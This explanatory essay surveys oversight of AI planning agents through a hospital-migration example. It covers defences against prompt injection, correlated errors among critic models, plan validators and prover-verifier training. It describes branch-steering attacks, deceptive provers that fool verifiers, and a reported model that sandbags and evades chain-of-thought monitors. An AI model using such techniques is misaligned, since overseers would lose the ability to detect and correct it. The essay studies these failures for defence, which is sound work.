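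SPA was tested on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Turning on the flow check cut attack success from 0.4% to zero and task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Both versions planned first, so the comparison measures only the effect of the flow check. The tests included no ordinary ReAct agent, so they can't show how much of the protection came from planning first. In a version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, the check cut task success from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%.

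The check prevented only four attacks and lowered task success by 24 points. The benchmark probably understates the check's value, though, because most of the attacks try to add an action, and a fixed plan already blocks those. The check is meant for subtler cases, such as a forged bank account in a payment the user wants to make. But it also rejects legitimate work, and about 53% of runs ended in a rejection. It would probably reject the hospital's allergy task, because the notes are untrusted and the tool that enters allergies should require trusted input. The rule can't distinguish the forged letter from the genuine notes around it. Girrens and Wang suggest that future versions could raise a value's trust level after an explicit check. At the hospital, a pharmacist might confirm the extracted allergies before the executor enters them.

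### When the next step depends on what turns up

A planner can't choose a step that depends on something it hasn't seen. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated room full of drawers, shelves and cabinets, where an agent has to find a vase and put it in a safe. A ReAct agent looks around and stops searching when it finds the vase. A planner that can't look first has to plan for every place the vase might be.

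Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw on harmless tasks happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when the program was already fixed. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator's program continued unchanged. The planner also has to know the form of each result in advance, so the researchers had to describe every tool's output format.

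The problem gets worse when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the next click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write branches for the situations it could foresee. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that look at the screen before each action.

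The records migration falls between these cases. Copying a ward's records takes the same steps whatever the records contain. But if 600 records lose their allergy field, the repair depends on the cause, and a planner can prepare only for the causes it anticipates. The hospital could let the executor run a small ReAct loop inside the repair step. A hostile line in the data could then redirect that step, but giving the executor only the tools its current step needs, as Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, would limit the damage. The hospital could also send the results back to the proposers for replanning, but hostile text in those results could then influence the plan, which fixing it in advance had prevented.

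### What a fixed plan leaves open

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this narrow guarantee "control-flow integrity", a term from computer security. An agent has it if only the user's instruction and other trusted information can determine the program it follows, so hostile data can't add a step to the plan. The guarantee still depends on the software that enforces it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value.

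If the plan has branches, data can still determine which one the executor takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and showed it with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their planner had sensibly included a step to close such notices, and the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Planned steps can also do harm when they receive the wrong values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows it only to search for files and move them. An attacker could use those two commands to find confidential files and copy them to a public drive.

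The planner may pursue the wrong goal. A user can paste hostile text into the request without noticing, and plan-then-execute, CaMeL and SPA all treat the request as trusted. Context minimisation guards against such text only when the model writes its reply, after the request has already shaped the agent's actions. A malicious tool's description can also contain instructions, and the planner normally reads it. SPA has a mode that hides tool descriptions from the planner and matches the plan to real tools afterwards, but about 75% of runs failed at the matching stage, and the agent completed only 14.1% of tasks even without the flow check. Girrens and Wang also exclude from their claims any failure caused by the model's own aims, so SPA offers no protection against a planner whose aims differ from its users'.

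Even an honest planner can plan badly. Xu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from ReWOO and found faulty reasoning in 51. An interpreter that cannot reorder steps will carry out a plan even when its steps are in the wrong order. Given the hospital's cheapest plan, it would delete the old database too early unless an evaluator had caught the mistake first.

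## Do several independent proposers and critics see different things?

With several plans to compare, the people approving them can do more than accept or refuse. The hospital managers, who have four, can see that running both systems side by side costs £100,000 more than copying everything in one night, and ask what they would get for the extra money. Comparing plans also exposes assumptions. If one plan includes a step for reading the free-text notes and the other three don't, somebody will probably ask what is in the notes. Several critics help to catch errors, because one may notice a flaw that another overlooks.

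This works only if the proposers and critics notice different things. Drexler asks for diversity in both roles, but using several AI systems may not be enough to provide it.

### Three critics and one blind spot

Suppose each of three critics misses a given flaw in the hospital's plan 20% of the time. If they miss it independently, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that half the time they share one blind spot and so behave like a single critic, while the other half they judge independently. The chance that all three miss the flaw becomes

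0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%,

which is thirteen times higher. No critic has become any worse, and none has coordinated with the others on purpose.

Adding more critics would barely help. Ten critics would still all miss the flaw 10% of the time, because the shared half of the problem doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the three critics shared a blind spot only a quarter of the time, the chance that all three miss the flaw would fall to 5.6%. The hospital should therefore care more about how its critics differ than about how many it has.

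### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer, in the hope that the separate versions contain different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

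Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

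Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

Drawing students from different universities didn't prevent this. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests, so it could never have supplied the right answer when the Virginia program was wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which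 parts had been hardest, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from the problem itself.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers allowed for shared faults. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies. The question is practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports, cheap code from language models has led people to try producing many implementations of one specification.

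### Do language models share mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, much more often than random guessing would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13%. The random baseline is somewhat unfair, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

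Shared mistakes matter most when one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent, mostly because both would be right. If they agree 80% of the time instead, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

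Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models resemble accurate judges, which explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Kim and colleagues found a mechanism that would produce this, in which a judge that shares a model's wrong belief marks its wrong answer as right.

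Critics may become less independent as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The study covered multiple-choice questions and can't show what causes the similarity, and all these models are now old.

Voting among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct models because those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

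An open agency can do better than a vote because its critics give reasons. If one critic out of three points out that a plan deletes the old database before checking the new one, the managers can look at the two steps and see that the critic is right. So they should read every objection rather than count how many critics agree. That takes attention, though. If each of three independent critics wrongly objects to 10% of the sound steps, 27% of the sound steps will get at least one false objection, and the managers may start to dismiss objections without considering them, as doctors often do with drug alerts.

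Sometimes no critic is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) analysed 37 models and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on each of six others, 36 models agreed on a wrong answer.

### Do proposers offer different plans?

Proposers need a different kind of test, because a planning task has many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure similarity. The highest possible score is 1, and unrelated answers score near 0.1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When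 asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same question share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

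Their own count of ideas is more useful for an open agency. Among 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river, while other ideas, such as pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, were each rare. If the same pattern holds for plans, which neither study tested, four requests for a migration plan would mostly return one familiar approach, and the unusual plan the managers would like to see would appear only occasionally.

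### Getting more variety

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, from a baseline of about 40%. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13.5. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

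It may be better to measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' texts compress much better together than apart, the models share patterns of writing. They removed the part of this effect that came only from which characters the models used. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. The excess of shared failures fell 48%, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, but stayed above chance.

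Differences in meaning barely predicted the excess, which was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. So two critics whose reports say very different things may still miss the same problems. Tieman and Markou looked only at pairs and didn't test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

Giving critics different information addresses the cause more directly. If every critic sees only the same incomplete inventory, using models from different developers won't reveal what is in the hospital's notes field. One critic could read a sample of the old records, another the hospital's past incident reports, and a third the new system's manual. Tieman and Markou cite research on groups in which varied information improved problem solving, but none of the model studies here gave critics different documents.

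Everyone also shares the task description. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and found faults by comparing them before anyone started programming. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different specification language, so they differed only in form. The hospital could ask a ward nurse and a database engineer to write the requirements separately, then discuss any requirement that appears on only one list.

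Managers can also give critics opposing briefs. One critic might argue for moving the clinics first and another against it, or a critic might be told to assume that a patient came to harm on the second night and find the step responsible. This takes little effort and makes a model look in places it would otherwise skip, but a brief can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A critic whose job is to object will also object to good plans. There is little direct evidence on opposing briefs. The closest result comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied in their wording and position, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

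The other prompts that they tried for a spread of answers gave similar results. One told the model to consider what most models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest prompts, the commonest idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. To count ideas, the researchers used the effective number

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of idea *i*, so that two equally common ideas give 2. It rose from 3.34 to at most 3.99, which could easily be chance.

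In the same data, some models answered with a list of several metaphors, and these lists supplied most of the unusual ones. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all answers but 1.86 among answers that offered only one. Asking one proposer for four different plans may therefore give more variety than asking four proposers for one plan each. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the lists came mainly from five of the 15 models. Having more plans also makes it more likely that the judge will choose one that only looks good.

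### How far apart are two plans?

The hospital still needs to tell whether its four plans really differ. Classical planning, in which a program searches for actions that lead from a formally described starting point to a goal, has measures for this. Some classical planners use them to return a set of plans that are at least a chosen distance apart. The simplest distance compares the actions in two plans:

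distance = 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan).

Two twelve-step plans that share nine steps contain fifteen different steps between them, so their distance is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. Other measures compare the situations that the plans pass through, or their causal links, which record which step provides what a later step needs. If the hospital's ward-by-ward plan and its clinics-first plan contain the same steps in a different order, their distance is 0 when only the steps are compared, but it can be greater than 0 when the situations are compared.

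| What the measure compares | Result for the two plans |
|---|---|
| Actions | Distance 0, because the steps are the same |
| Situations along the way | Clearly different, because on the first night one plan puts a ward at risk and the other a clinic |
| Causal links | Almost the same, because each copy still supplies the records for its own check |

A manager who worries about patient safety would want the measure that compares situations. Plans written by language models are harder to compare, because someone first has to decide whether "export the records" and "copy the data out" are the same action.

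None of these measures detects a shared omission, because four plans can differ greatly and still all leave the allergy notes behind. To detect one, the hospital has to measure failures, as Knight and Leveson did. It could plant 50 known flaws in old plans and give them to its three critics. If each critic misses ten and their misses are independent, hardly any flaw should escape all three. If five do, half of each critic's misses are shared by all three, and the hospital should replace one critic or give it different documents to read. The test can't cover flaws that nobody thought to plant.

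## What form must a plan take for others to check it?

Critics can find a flaw in a plan only if the plan's wording reveals it. An evaluator read the hospital's cheapest plan and noticed that step nine deletes the old database before step ten compares the records. Software might also have detected this, depending on how the proposer wrote step nine.

### One step, written four ways

In prose, the proposer might write "Once the copy is complete, we will retire the old database." A numbered hierarchy splits the same step into parts:

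```
9     Retire the old database
9.1     Stop new entries
9.2     Delete all files
10    Compare old and new records
```

Researchers in classical planning have used a formal language called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, since 1998. A PDDL plan is a list of named actions, such as `(delete-database old new)`. A separate file defines each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false:

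```
(:action delete-database
  :parameters (?old ?new)
  :precondition (and (online ?old) (compared ?old ?new))
  :effect (not (online ?old)))
```

A restricted program is a list of steps that an interpreter can run directly. In SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built to resist prompt injection, the step would look roughly like this:

```
{ "type": "tool", "tool": "delete_database",
  "args": { "name": "old_records" }, "output": "report",
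  "intent": "Free the server for the new system",
  "output_semantics": "Confirms that the files are gone" }
```

| Form | What a machine can verify | What a person can read | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Almost nothing for certain, though a language model can look for problems | Everything, without training | What "complete" and "retire" mean |
| Numbered hierarchy | Total cost and time, if each step lists its own | The outline at a glance, and the detail where it matters | Why step 9 comes before step 10 |
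| PDDL | That each step can run in its turn and that the plan reaches the goal | The list of actions; the definitions take training | Whatever the definitions omit |
| Restricted program | That each value exists before a step uses it, and may go to that tool | The order of tool calls and the stated intent | What the tool does internally, and whether the intent is true |

SPA's planner must give an intent for every step that calls a tool or a quarantined model. The checker confirms that the intent is there but doesn't test it. It would probably accept the plan that deletes first, because neither step uses the other's result. The hospital would want both SPA's checks on where data may go and PDDL's checks on whether the plan works.

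### How a plan validator works

A plan validator is a program that simulates a plan one step at a time. Let *s* be the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action *a* can run only if all its preconditions are among them, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. After it runs, the new set of facts is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. The plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final set contains every fact in the goal.

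After step eight of the hospital's cheapest plan, both databases are online and the new one holds a copy of the records, but nobody has compared the two. Step nine requires that comparison to have been made, so the validator rejects the plan and identifies the missing fact. If the engineer who wrote the definitions had forgotten that precondition, the validator would still reject the plan at step ten, provided the definition of "compare" requires both databases to be online. If the engineer had forgotten both preconditions, the validator would accept the plan.

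Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. With 20 possible actions, there are 20¹² (about 4 quadrillion) sequences of twelve steps, but the validator examines only the one it receives. The validator can therefore be small enough for engineers to inspect, and its verdict doesn't depend on which AI system wrote the plan. Later versions of PDDL include durations and quantities, so a validator could also check the 48 hours and the £200,000.

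The verdict is only as reliable as the definitions. If they treat "the records" as a single item, a plan that leaves the allergy notes behind counts as valid. A proposer that wrote both the plan and the definitions could also omit a precondition that its plan breaks. The hospital's own engineers should therefore write the definitions, preferably before they see any plan. The same problem arises on a larger scale with formal specifications and proofs.

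### Why this step, why not that one, and what if?

Explainable planning is the study of how planning software can answer people's questions about a plan. For example, a manager might ask why the plan stops new entries before the copy. The software can remove that step and run the validator again. If the plan then fails at the comparison because the two databases no longer match, the failure shows the manager why the step is needed.

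If a manager asks why the plan doesn't move the wards first, the software can add "wards first" as a constraint, plan again and show the two plans together. It may find that no valid plan starts with the wards, or that one does but takes 53 hours. If the manager asks what happens when each ward takes six hours to copy instead of three, the validator runs the same plan with the new duration and identifies the first step that misses its deadline.

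These answers come from the definitions, so they hold whatever the proposer's motives were. They can still be unreadable, as the rover team found when MAPGEN listed hundreds of clashing constraints. A language model could help by turning the manager's question into a constraint and the answer into ordinary sentences. If the manager instead asks a language model why it wrote a step in a prose plan, the model will give a plausible reason, but no software can test that reason against the plan.

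### Does an executor's need for clear plans help people?

Drexler expects plans to be readable because executors have to act on them, and he makes a weaker claim for human readers. How explicit a plan must be depends on the executor. An interpreter that knows twenty operations needs every step spelled out, which also helps human readers. A capable language model can act on "retire the old database" and work out the details itself, so the plan may never mention deleting the database. As executors improve, Drexler's reason for expecting readable plans gets weaker. The plan could also reach the executor as a list of numbers that no person can read. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Drexler wrote that capable systems could probably explain such messages to people, but that it would be unwise to rely on this.

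His safeguard is for evaluators to reject badly explained plans. This seems sensible, but it rewards proposers for convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

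The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the prover was in a "helpful" role and wrong when it was in a "sneaky" role. Before each new round, they trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, so old tricks stopped working.

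By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But the prover's accuracy had risen only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the prover's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% with correctness training alone.

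One of the tests bears directly on Drexler's safeguard. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. Some of these provers scored well with fewer than 20% of their answers correct, and small verifiers could still be fooled this way until about the fourth round. An evaluator that favours well-explained plans may be just as easy to fool unless someone has trained it on deceptive ones. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest this may be because a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. This result is a reason to be cautious about using one model in every role. All of these experiments also used problems with known answers, which aren't available for checking a plan such as a hospital migration.

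Kim and Lee later split the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution for a small verifier. The solver, built on the much older Llama 2, was 57.0% accurate, and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single prover trained for both jobs reached only 22.3%, though this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the translations. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a cheaper test, in which a weaker model receives part of a stronger model's reasoning and tries to continue it. The hospital could similarly give a weaker model the first six steps of a plan and see whether it can continue.

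A translator would suit an open agency because the proposer could work in any form while a second model wrote the plan for its readers. But Kim and Lee count a translation as "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer, so a translation that meets their definition may still give reasons that the solver never used.

### A clear plan can still leave out its reasons

A plan is readable if others can follow it, and faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led the proposer to it. Suppose a proposer recommends a storage supplier because it read that supplier's advertising among the background documents, but gives reliability as the reason. Every step of the plan could be clear, valid and within budget, and the plan would still be unfaithful.

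Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding how a model reasoned. That standard works for a step that a validator can check, but less well when the managers choose between several acceptable plans, because a proposer can slant the whole set without getting any step wrong.

Evaluators could look for the missing reasons in the proposer's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why this text can be informative. First, nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can send information back to earlier ones only through the words the model writes, so long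 enough reasoning has to pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. A model may keep the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text. Training that rewards only results may make the text drift away from ordinary English, and training the text to look good may make it less faithful. An open agency could cause this last problem by accident if managers chose plans partly by reading the proposers' chains of thought and developers trained new models on those choices. The models would then learn to write thoughts that managers like.

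*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The storage recommendation would score well on legibility but badly on coverage.

Chains of thought have since become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

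OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade, and says it has seen no sign of the model hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring only if the flags didn't depend much on the chain of thought, because a monitor that looks for incriminating text will raise fewer flags when the model writes less of it.

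Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word and can therefore do more reasoning without writing it down. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) did not necessarily blame this design for the change in Astra, but they feared that other companies would adopt it and take it further. That would weaken an open agency that depends on proposers' stated reasons, but it would not affect a validator, which never uses them.

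### Checking a plan without seeing all of it

Several outside parties may need to check the hospital's plan. The new system's supplier has to know that the steps suit its software, and a privacy regulator has to know that no patient data will leave the hospital. Neither should see the full plan, because it also contains passwords, rival suppliers' prices and a list of weak points.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) provide a vocabulary for this in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The paper divides structured transparency into five components, which apply to the plan as follows.

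| Component | What it guarantees | For the hospital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The validator runs in sealed hardware, so its operator never sees the passwords |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't reveal the inputs | The supplier learns "fails at step nine" but can't work out a rival's price |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The managers' digital signature shows which version they submitted |
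| Output verification | The processing was correct | An auditor confirms that the validator ran on that version |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Opening the full plan takes both a manager and the privacy officer |

Drexler's July 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia* uses the term in the same sense and cites the 2020 paper, but he applies it to security monitoring and to agreements between states, such as those that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. In his 2023 post on open agencies, he calls for plans that others can see but doesn't use the term. One tool from the 2024 essay, a limit on the number of queries, would also help the hospital, because a supplier that could submit hundreds of trial plans might infer the prices from the verdicts.

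Trask and colleagues also describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can copy it, and it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others. The third is that a trusted overseer can solve the first two problems, but then has all the information and needs oversight too.

If a plan is divided among its checkers so that one evaluator sees only step nine and another only step ten, neither can notice that the deletion comes before the comparison. Some checker has to see the whole plan, and a validator is a good candidate because it can return a verdict without passing on the details. The hospital would still need to show that the validator is sound. It could publish the validator's code and the definitions of the actions while keeping the plan private, as long as the definitions don't reveal the weak points.

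## How well can the consequences of a plan be forecast before approval?

A validator can confirm that the hospital's plan reaches its goal if every step works as the engineers defined it. It can't determine whether a ward takes three hours to copy, or whether a doctor will open a blank allergy field at three in the morning. The evaluators have to forecast these things. They can rehearse the plan in a simulator or on a copy of the real system, ask a model to predict the result of each step, or estimate the probability of specific outcomes that matter, such as "doctors cannot see allergies for more than ten minutes".

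### Rehearsing the plan on a copy

Engineers can run the migration scripts on a copy of the old database and compare the records afterwards. If 600 records lose their allergy field, the engineers can see this before it harms a patient. The copy also contains the free-text notes that all four proposers may have overlooked, so a rehearsal can catch a mistake that every AI system involved would make. But no doctors log in to a test server overnight, so the rehearsal reveals little about how the plan will affect people at work.

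When no copy of the environment exists, a language model can simulate it. ToolEmu, a test bed from 2023, used a language model to make up the results of an agent's tool calls, so that researchers could see the agent's mistakes without running real tools. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulator to build 75,180 training examples for a safety checker. But a simulated tool returns plausible results, which may differ from the real tool's. If the model hasn't learned that old hospital systems keep allergies in notes, the simulated database won't have a notes field, and the rehearsal will go smoothly.

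### Asking a model what each step will do

A world model predicts the results of actions. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model as a world model for websites and compares the predicted results of several actions before taking one. Agents can also search by trying a route and going back, but this is often impractical on real websites. WebDreamer performed about as well as this kind of search and was four to five times more efficient.

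Safety researchers have since used prediction to look for harm. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that groups an agent's possible situations into a limited number of types, learns how likely the agent is to move from one type to another, and can step in before the agent reaches a forbidden one.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch delayed harm, such as when an agent upgrades the computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The code now works, and a check that looks only at the current action would approve the upgrade. But the package manager and other services depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. SafePred has a language model describe the immediate and long-term effects of each proposed action, compares them with written safety policies, and sends risky actions back to the agent with an explanation.

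SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the policies from 93.2% to 100% on the long-term risks in OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks. The percentages imply about 44 such tasks, so the improvement is about three tasks. Chen and colleagues also had several checkers label individual steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe steps, compared with 89.5% and 5.2% for a checker that makes no predictions. These steps came from tests of prompt injection, which Chen and colleagues class as a short-term risk, so prediction had little chance to help. If false alarms were independent, a 4.5% rate would produce at least one on about 42% of plans with twelve safe steps.

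*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written predictions with numbers. A small neural network keeps a numerical summary of everything the agent has done, predicts how the next action will change it, and turns the prediction into a risk score. This takes about 25 milliseconds per action, while SafePred took at least seven seconds in the same tests. The table gives the paper's results for four of the seven checks it compared. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe runs the check intervened in, followed by the percentage of safe runs it intervened in.

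| Check | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard (predicts in numbers) | 96.3 / 3.7 | 76.9 / 29.4 | 74.2 / 13.6 | 77.2 / 9.8 |
| SafePred (predicts in words) | 37.0 / 44.4 | 33.5 / 5.1 | 37.5 / 1.2 | 14.7 / 30.8 |
| TRACES (tracks risk over the run) | 96.3 / 33.3 | 35.0 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 72.8 / 36.1 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 (judges the current action) | 55.6 / 59.3 | 76.6 / 19.6 | 25.3 / 1.9 | 37.0 / 0.9 |

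DreamGuard learned from other runs of SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. On AgentDojo, with the same settings, it interrupted nearly three in ten safe runs and detected barely more attacks than AgentDoG-1.5, which makes no predictions. The SafetyDrift figures are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so one run would change either rate by almost four percentage points. SafePred also did far worse here than in its designers' own tests. A hospital considering such a check would have to try it on its own past plans, because the published rates depend so much on the benchmark and on who ran the test.

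The best evidence that prediction helps comes from Xiong and colleagues, whose checker writes a short forecast of how the task will continue and then uses it to judge the situation. On LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks when planning long tasks, attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time without any guard, 21.1% with a version of the checker trained without forecasting, and 7.5% with the full checker. Giving the checker the true continuation instead of its own forecast lowered the rate only slightly more, to 5.3%.

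The consequences of long chains of steps remain hard to forecast. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses all 575 mistakes that its checker made on its benchmarks. The checker missed 268 unsafe cases, 47 of which involved risk spread over several steps. The other 307 mistakes were false alarms, which came mainly from overcaution, such as objecting to a sensitive tool that the user had authorised.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models whether a particular future step would break a rule. Several models caught far fewer of the risky steps when they had to look beyond the next step, although their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most steps are harmless. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but misses every risky step.

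Zhao and colleagues then gave forecasts to working agents. The table shows results for one agent, built on the model Qwen3.5-27B, on digital office tasks with rules about access and privacy. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| What the agent received | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| A forecast when it asked for one | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| A compulsory forecast that could block an action | 85.1 | 82.4 |
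| The same blocking, with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The opposite of the forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The action's real result, from a copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

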